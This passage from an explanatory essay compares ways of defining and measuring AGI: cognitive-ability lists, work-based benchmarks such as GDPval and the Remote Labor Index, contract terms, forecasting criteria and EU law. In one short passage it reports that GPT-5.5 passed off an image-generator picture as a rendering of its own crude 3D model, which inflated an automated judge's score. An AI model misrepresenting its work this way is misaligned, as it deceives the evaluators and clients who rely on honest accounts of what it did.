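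The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are better protected than the old puzzles because the designers made them different from the public ones and treated two games as too similar if one short program could solve both. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that it can work out the rules and aim of a small, predictable world by experimenting. It is much weaker evidence that Astra could learn to run a restaurant, where the results of a decision may take months to appear and customers' tastes change in the meantime. The format of the games may also affect scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning, whereas the foundation had taken the success of the Duke harness as proof that perception was not the obstacle. If the paper is right, a high score may partly reflect skill at reading grids of numbers, which few other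 tasks require.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against the idea of general systems, agree with Chollet that learning matters more than a list of skills. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) in place of AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to tasks outside the human domain that have "utility". They would measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

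Speed is easier to measure than anything in Chollet's formula, but it brings back the problem the formula was meant to solve. A system that already knows a task needs no time to learn it, so developers could raise its score by giving it more data and built-in knowledge. The requirement to exceed humans at everything is also too strict, because most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine can do better than that. Changing the requirement to "match or exceed" would fix this.

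The choice of tasks is harder to fix. The formal definition covers "any task" that humans can do, but the paper's opening summary describes SAI as exceeding humans at "anything important that we can do". This second class of tasks depends entirely on what counts as important. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards, but leave the choice to others because they consider it largely irrelevant to their argument.

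The definition of "important" would certainly affect a verdict on whether a system has achieved SAI. Suppose a system can learn any office job within a week but cannot learn to look after a small child. If importance means market value, the unpaid childcare that parents do has no weight, and the system could pass. If importance means what most people agree is important, it fails. "Anything important" is therefore a task class that nobody has specified yet, and its weighting depends on what "important" means. This does little harm to SAI as a research goal, since a laboratory can try to make its systems learn faster without settling what matters most, but it would have to settle that question if it claimed to have achieved SAI.

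## Human abilities as the list of tasks

Psychologists have spent more than a century sorting human mental abilities into types, and the resulting lists can serve as a task class. *A Definition of AGI* uses such a list to score AI systems from 0% to 100%. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, scored 57%. Google DeepMind has since proposed a different list. Both proposals required decisions about which human abilities to include and which humans to compare a machine with.

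### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, introduced the DeepMind grid of level against breadth. It defines the levels by comparison with people but does not list any tasks. The lowest level is "emerging", for a system about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Breadth is either narrow or general, and a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks.

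Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models at "emerging AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) explains that the level in their scheme that fits most earlier ideas of AGI is "competent AGI", which no public system had reached.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the two-way split between narrow and general systems with five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes these levels and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection to the split. The objection is a good one, because with only two categories, a chess program and a system that can do all the work of a law office may both count as narrow, although a regulator would want to treat them very differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine generality with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity to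 give each system an "agentic profile". Adding levels still doesn't define the task class, because someone has to decide whether contracts and litigation are one field or two before counting how many fields a system covers.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, gives a list of abilities, which Todd contrasts with DeepMind's vague "wide range" in *Do we already have AGI?* The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Psychologists built the theory mainly by factor analysis, which groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow CHC theory, explicitly or not.

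The theory has three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow ones such as scanning a page for a symbol at the bottom. The number of abilities varies between versions. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a list of 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) counts nine broad abilities and about 70 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains, each worth 10% of the total.

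| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
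| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple arithmetic quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

General knowledge, for example, has five areas worth two points each: commonsense, science, social science, history and culture. To get the points for commonsense, a system has to score above 85% on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and above 80% on another about everyday morality, with internet search switched off. For science, it has to get the top mark in American Advanced Placement exams, which about a fifth of candidates or fewer achieve. It earns one point for a top mark in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and both points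 for top marks in two. A system that knows no biology can therefore get full marks for science, so a score of 100% would not mean that it could do everything the test covers.

In terms of the full claim, the narrow abilities make up the task class and the thresholds are the bar. The resource budget changes from test to test. Search is off for commonsense but on for current affairs, for example. The tests are also less fixed than in an ordinary benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, suggest datasets for some of them, and leave evaluators to use the best tests available, so two people could give the same model somewhat different scores. (An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.)

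The equal weights again depend on how the list is divided. In the 16-ability version of CHC theory, storing and retrieving long-term memories count as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also merged them, each of the nine domains would count for a ninth of the total, and GPT-5 would have scored 61%. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable and recommend publishing the ten domain scores as well as the total. Some critics object to averaging the domains at all.

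### What GPT-5 missed

GPT-5 missed 43 points. It lost 16 of these on tests of seeing and hearing, including working memory for images and sounds, and another four because it often made up facts. It also lost all ten points for storing new memories. In those tests, a system might have to recall the ending of a draft novel from the day before, or lay out a balance sheet in a format that the user discussed with it earlier in the week. A language model doesn't normally keep learning from its conversations after it has been trained, so any new information it needs has to be in its current input.

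Developers get around this by giving models very long inputs or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't work for jobs that build up weeks of context. This is fair criticism of these workarounds, but the tests would not exclude a better one. A chat program that kept notes and searched them could probably recall the address. Whether the model should then get the points depends on whether the notes count as part of the system, much as Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on its harness.

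GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have scored anything newer. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also used the original scores. Current models would probably do better. For example, GPT-5 got no points for working out an unstated rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra does this well, and it is much of what ARC-AGI-3 requires.

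*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives newer profiles on a different scale, which cannot be converted into an AGI score. Two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall. The systems had similar profiles, with strengths in factual knowledge, language and social cognition. The weakest areas included object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) and planning actions.

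Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, estimates a 50% chance that a system will score 95% or more by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), the essay his forecast accompanies, argues that ordinary research and engineering are enough to close most of the remaining gap.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a threshold for each test but don't report giving the whole set of tests to a sample of well-educated adults, so it is unclear how many such adults would score 100%.

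The DeepMind list also has ten entries, which Burnell and colleagues call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it across all ten faculties.

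Their protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system private tasks that each target a particular ability. The tasks come in various formats, and some are easy for people while others are hard. An independent third party audits both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample represents the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma.
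3. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and customers use them together. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Including tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, a test meant to measure its memory measures how well it searches instead.

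So far the protocol is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and say that good tests are scarce for several faculties. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one of the winners, zxsimon, describes developing a test of executive functions for the competition.

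### Abilities that everyone shares

CHC theory describes how people differ, so it may omit an ability that nearly all adults share, however much they rely on it. A machine might lack such an ability. One example is object permanence, a weak area in the workplace profiles. Babies acquire it, so adult intelligence tests don't need to check for it. If psychologists asked 1,000 adults whether a ball still exists after it has rolled behind a sofa, everyone would get it right, and a factor analysis would have to leave the question out because the answers wouldn't vary.

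Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the problem by adding questions that would be pointless in a test for adults, such as the one about the glass bottle. They also ask whether the events in a video are physically possible. Burnell and colleagues base DeepMind's list on broader evidence, including experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. If an injury leaves someone unable to recognise objects, doctors learn that recognising objects is a separate ability, even if everyone else does it perfectly.

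These replies reduce the number of gaps without showing that none remain. DeepMind's list includes remembering to do something when the occasion arises, such as buying milk on the next trip to the shop. *A Definition of AGI* has no separate test for this ability. People may share other abilities that nobody has thought to list because nobody has met an adult without them. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and do not claim it is a definitive account of cognition.

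### Human tests taken by machines

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* considers whether applying CHC theory to language models is a category error. Its starting hypothesis is that their scores on human tests will have little correlation with how well they actually perform.

A test could measure something different in a machine than it does in a person. A person who repeats four nonsense words has to hold them in mind, but a language model still has the words in its input, so its task is closer to copying them from a sheet of paper. A chatbot's reaction time depends partly on the user's internet connection. Such differences can also make a test harder for the machine. Most language models receive text in chunks that may be several letters long, so counting the letters in "raspberry" is difficult for them in a way it isn't for a child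 who can read.

Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions in case a model has memorised the answers, and they usually treat a high score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each faculty in several formats, so that a quirk of one format doesn't decide the result. They say their list concerns what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses.

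This last reply works if each test is just a task. A model that repeats the nonsense words has done that task, even if it did so by copying. But few people care about that task for its own sake. The test is interesting because people's scores on it are related to how well they do many other things, and psychologists have decades of data on such relationships. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work in machines. Until they do, a profile is good evidence of how a model performs on the tests, but only suggestive evidence of the abilities named in the profile's headings.

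### Which humans set the bar

"Human" could refer to a typical adult, the best expert in each field, or humanity as a whole. Aguilera Briones points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. His example is the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. The scores in *A Definition of AGI* did not support it, because a system can outperform an adult on many tasks and still have no long-term memory.

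Even the standard of a well-educated adult is hard to define. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything they test, which takes more than a degree. Yet some of their thresholds are modest. An essay score of four out of six on the GRE, an exam for applicants to American graduate schools, earns all three writing points. A graduate might easily reach that score and still fail the test of musical judgement.

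The median adult is just as hard to find, because few people are average or better at everything. Suppose that scores on the ten DeepMind faculties follow bell curves and that each pair has a correlation of 0.5, near the top of the usual range for human mental tests. Each score then behaves like the sum of a part shared by all ten faculties and a part specific to that faculty, with the two parts varying equally. A person is above the median on all ten only if the shared part is high enough to make up for their lowest specific part, which is true of one person in 11.

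By symmetry, one person in 11 is below the median on all ten faculties. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would therefore match or beat only about 9% of people on all ten. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above every median as matching at least half their sample, which is true of each faculty separately. The gap between the figure for each faculty and the figure for all ten is much smaller for their top profile, the 99th percentile on every faculty. At most 1% of people could beat that system on any given faculty, so at most 10% could beat it on one or more.

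No single person could meet a standard based on the best expert in each field. A standard based on humanity as a whole is higher still, and it also enlarges the task class. A well-educated adult may speak two or three languages, while humanity together speaks about 7,000. Changing the standard from that adult to humanity adds thousands of languages that a system has to translate and raises the quality required in each. *A Definition of AGI* explicitly excludes the humanity-wide standard as a superhuman aggregate.

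A defender can reply that each bar suits a different question. An employer may want to know whether a system can work alongside an ordinary graduate, and a government may want to know whether it could outdo a country's entire scientific workforce. The ambiguity causes problems mainly when someone shows that a system meets the lower bar and then draws conclusions that require the higher one.

### Is the human range an arbitrary choice?

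Hendrycks and colleagues look to humans as "the only existing example of general intelligence". Goldfeder and colleagues would call this circular, but the argument can start from what people do rather than from a definition. People farm, write music, run hospitals and build telescopes, and no other animal does nearly as much. That range makes humans a sensible model of breadth, even for someone who thinks wider ranges are possible.

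With humans as the only example of general intelligence, however, it is hard to tell which human abilities matter for breadth and which happen to come with being human. A physicist who has been deaf from birth could lose up to 12 points on the tests of hearing and of memory for sounds, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines. Their list also leaves out abilities that people don't have, such as perceiving distances with laser pulses (LiDAR), so a system could gain many of these without its profile changing.

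There is also a practical argument for using the human range. People designed their offices, tools and instructions for one another, so a system with roughly human abilities could take on many kinds of existing work without anyone redesigning the workplace. This justifies comparing machines with people for many purposes, but it gives less support to including every human ability or weighting them all equally.

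### Whether bodily skills belong

Five of the 16 broad abilities in CHC theory are sensory or physical rather than strictly mental: smell, touch, the sense of one's own movements, physical coordination and speed of movement. If Hendrycks and colleagues had added these five with the same weight as the others, and GPT-5 had scored zero on them, its total would have fallen from 57% to 38%.

They left out physical abilities because they wanted to test the mind, not how well a system's sensors and moving parts work. This has some appeal, since a surgeon who injures her hands doesn't become less intelligent, and chatbots have no physical abilities to test. Morris and colleagues did not require a body either. Burnell and colleagues include motor control but do not cover touch and smell in detail, though they note that both could be useful in cooking or manufacturing.

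Other researchers do count such skills. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a measure of generality that is also based on CHC theory but includes a sensory and motor domain. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives a reason to include these skills, citing the view, found in a large body of work in cognitive science, that higher thought is rooted in perception and action.

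A test could separate mental from physical ability by giving a system a good robot and checking whether the system can learn to control it. Tying a knot takes hands, but learning to tie one also takes perception, planning and practice, all of which *A Definition of AGI* counts as mental when a task is on a screen. The paper also awards points for moving a mouse pointer quickly and for having a natural-sounding voice, which are hard to describe as purely mental abilities. In practice, its list covers roughly what a person can do through a computer. That is a useful task class for an employer who wants office work done, but a system could score 100% without being able to do physical tasks such as making a bed.

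## Work, contracts and law as sources of the task list

Employers pay people to do an enormous range of tasks, and governments keep detailed records of them. Paid work is therefore an obvious source for a task class, and may seem less arbitrary than a psychologist's list of abilities. Lists drawn from contracts, bets and laws are usually much shorter, because two parties or a regulator needed a verdict they could act on.

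### The Charter and the employment test

OpenAI's 2018 Charter requires an AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI relies on this definition in its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But the Charter doesn't specify a unit for measuring work, a test, or who decides whether a project has succeeded.

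OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes AGI more loosely, as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out the class of tasks. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year are less about a future AGI and more about the present.

"Outperform" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to quality alone or to both quality and price. If a system translated contracts as well as a human translator at a hundredth of the price, few firms would keep paying the translator's rate, but the system would not have outperformed the translator on quality.

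The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a similar standard in 2005. He wrote that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to perform "the tasks for which humans get paid" (quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues). His employment test measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. This bar is lower than the Charter's, because a machine doesn't have to do a job better than the person it replaces. The test also gives a fraction, so it doesn't require a definition of "most". Many separate programs could together score well on it, but Nilsson wanted systems that people could teach to do new jobs.

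### Most of what?

Suppose a firm employs two clerks, a bookkeeper, an engineer and a manager, each for 40 hours a week. A system can do all of the clerks' work, most of the bookkeeper's, and none of the engineer's or manager's.

| Job | People | Tasks the system can do | Weekly hours those tasks take | Hourly wage | Weekly wages for those hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 2 | 7 of 7 | 80 of 80 | $15 | $1,200 of $1,200 |
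| Bookkeeper | 1 | 5 of 6 | 30 of 40 | $30 | $900 of $1,200 |
| Engineer | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 40 | $40 | $0 of $1,600 |
| Manager | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 40 | $50 | $0 of $2,000 |
| Total | 5 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | | $2,100 of $6,000 (35%) |

The system can do most of the firm's work, measured by tasks or hours. But it can completely replace only the two clerks, who hold 40% of the jobs, and the work it can do accounts for only 35% of the wages.

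A definition that measures economic value by wages has to specify a date, because wages change once machines do the work. If the firm hands over everything the system can do and stops paying people for it, the weekly wage bill falls to $3,900. All of that pays for work the system can't do, so the system's share of current wages is zero, even though it is as capable as before.

Real figures also vary with the unit. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Those tasks make up 34% of working hours. Robots can compete with people on cost for 0.3% of job tasks. Any of these figures could be cited as the share of work that robots can do, but they measure different things. The last adds a price limit to the resource budget and is probably the one an employer would care about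 most. Aguilera Briones considers economic definitions of AGI indeterminate until there is evidence that machines are actually replacing labour.

### Two samples of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from American economic statistics. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their real work. A task might ask for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file.

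GDPval's full set has 1,320 tasks, but the main results come from a smaller set of 220, five for each occupation. Those 220 cover only 14% of the tasks in O\*NET, the US government database that Patwardhan and colleagues used to describe the occupations. GDPval leaves out physical work, work that depends on talking to other people, and work that requires a company's own software. Its nursing tasks, for example, include only work that a nurse could hand over as a file.

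Every task counts equally towards the score. If tasks were weighted by dollar value, the most expensive one, worth about $32,000, would carry 6% of the weight in the full set rather than less than 0.1%.

The judges were other experts in the same occupation, who compared the model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the expert's or better. Like any average, this win rate mixes breadth with level, so it doesn't mean that the model could do 47.6% of the tasks.

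The result also depends heavily on the standard for success. GPT-5's win rate against the experts was 39.0%, but when new graders reviewed a sample of its losing work, they rated only about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. More often, they found it acceptable but weaker than the expert's. If the standard were "good enough to use", GPT-5 would probably have passed on about 80% of the tasks.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from individual projects rather than national statistics. They listed the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that would be hard to test, such as local photography, which requires someone to be there, and improving a website's search ranking, which takes time to show results. They then bought samples of past work from freelancers and added some projects from elsewhere. The index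 has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, product design and audio production. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

For each project, three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the first results, the best system, an agent called Manus, passed six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720, which is 1.2% of the $143,991 total.

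Weighting projects by value also changes the order of the systems. Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858 in total, while GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180.

### Why the two measures disagree

GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The gap was wider for GPT-5.2, which won or tied 70.9% of its GDPval comparisons, according to OpenAI, but completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects.

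Both scores have since risen. OpenAI reported 83.0% on GDPval for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports Remote Labor Index scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic published in November: 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

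Project length alone does not seem to explain why the index is harder than GDPval. The average project in the index took a professional 28.9 hours, compared with about seven for a GDPval task, and models do worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But within the index, the Center for AI Safety found that success does not fall as projects get longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, and still fail to transcribe music that a professional could write down quickly.

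The difference in the kind of work is probably more important. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Lawyers, nurses and sales managers all write reports, so a system that writes good reports can do some of the work of all three. GDPval therefore covers a broad range of occupations but a less broad range of activities. The index includes more 3D models, animations and sound, which are difficult for current systems to make and check.

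Performance also depends on how complete the instructions are. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The projects in the index also come with a written brief and all the necessary files, so complete instructions probably explain more of the gap between either benchmark and an ordinary job than of the gap between the two benchmarks.

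Scores on the index can also depend on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.25% from human evaluators. For one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a proper rendering of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it to notice this, and AI systems are still poor at using such software.

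Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the index comes from bigger budgets and better harnesses rather than better models. In the newer tests, each model had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its work. Fable 5 also had $150 to spend on each project, three times the usual limit, because it costs more to run. These are reasonable conditions for finding out what a model can do.

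Neither benchmark tests a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that a system could take over a profession. Their employer, Epoch AI, later tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though a model could fall short of that standard on every task and still earn two-thirds of the marks.

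### A profit target and an expert panel

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had rights to use OpenAI's technology except for AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The board had a stake in that decision, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter gave Microsoft little basis for challenging it.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial criterion for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had developed systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Such a criterion is attractive in a contract because profits are easier to estimate than intelligence.

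The profit criterion does not specify a class of tasks, and profit is a poor guide to breadth. A system that only designed successful drugs might earn $100 billion, while one that could do every office job might earn much less if competitors offered the same thing and drove down the price. The criterion is a sensible way to decide when investors have had their return, but it does not describe general intelligence in any of the usual senses.

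OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Once the panel did so, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and include any built after AGI.

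The panel reduced the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. But the announcement gave the panel no list of tasks, weighting or threshold to apply. The companies revised their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's revenue payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so a verdict on AGI would no longer stop them.

### Short lists for forecasts and bets

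Metaculus, a forecasting website, needs criteria that will let it close a question and score people's predictions. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI asks for a single system that can do all four of the following:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions, which test common sense by asking what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to.
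- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The question about the "first general AI system" has four harder requirements:

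- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and try hard to expose the machine.
- Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware.
- Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a collection of exam-style questions known as MMLU.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

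Both questions require one unified system, which rules out a collection of specialist programs. The MMLU requirement is also well designed, because it combines an average with a minimum for each subject. A system that scored 92% in 56 subjects and 40% in the remaining one would average 91% but still fail.

The lists are nevertheless very short, and a system has to pass every item, so a single odd requirement can decide the outcome. Read strictly, the "weakly general" criteria exclude any model that saw more than ten SAT exams in training, which a model trained on the whole internet probably did, even if it answers every question correctly. Such limits help to separate learning from memorisation, but a system could also meet every other requirement of the general standard and fail only on the toy car task. The criteria are useful for forecasting because people can agree on what would satisfy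 them. They are less useful as a definition, since few people would change their minds about a system's breadth because of its result on one Atari game.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a longer list for a bet in 2024. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide:

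1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
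6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough to win an Oscar, again with little or no help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with as little help.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

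Marcus used this list again in September 2026, when Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

The requirement of eight gives each task equal weight and permits two failures. Since three of the tasks call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, a system has to do at least one of those to pass, which almost no individual human could. Even a Nobel laureate would have to manage seven others, including the legal briefs and the 10,000 lines of code. Passing would therefore be impressive, but failing would be little evidence about whether a system has the breadth of an ordinary person. The evidence from a pass would also be much weaker if different systems did different tasks, because no single system would have shown the whole range.

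### General-purpose models in European law

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose models count as "general-purpose" have certain duties, such as documenting how they built a model and giving information to firms that build products on it. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however the company sells it. Other firms must also be able to build the model into a variety of systems. Models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release are exempt.

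The definition doesn't list any tasks or explain how many make a wide range. A recital suggests that a model should count as having significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by a method that doesn't need human labels. Recitals help courts interpret the law but are not themselves rules.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 replaced this with a measure of training computation. Under their indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission included language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It included images and video because one model can produce many kinds of them. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed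 to pose systemic risk, which brings additional duties.

The guidelines recognize that the rule can be wrong in either direction. One of their examples is a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations. It generates text and is well over the threshold, but it is not a general-purpose model because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model below the threshold can also qualify if it is general enough. A company first assesses its own model, and the Commission can disagree.

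The table below sets out the main definitions and tests in this part of the debate.

| Definition or test | Task class | Weighting | Bar | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work | Not specified | Outperform humans at most of it | Not specified |
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs people do for pay | Each job equally | Acceptable work; the result is a fraction | Not specified |
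| GDPval | Computer-based tasks from 44 occupations | Each task equally | At least as good as an expert's work | Experts in the same occupation |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Each project equally | Acceptable to a client and as good as a professional's work | Three human evaluators |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, reported 2023 terms | None | None | Ability to earn about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board |
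| OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 terms | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Expert panel, after OpenAI declares AGI |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Four tests | All required | A threshold for each test | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, "first general" | Four harder tests | All required | A threshold for each test | Metaculus |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten tasks | Each task equally | Success at eight | Panel of judges |
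| EU AI Act and guidelines | "A wide range of distinct tasks" | Not specified | Competence, with computation and output as indicators | The company, then the Commission |

### What training computation can show

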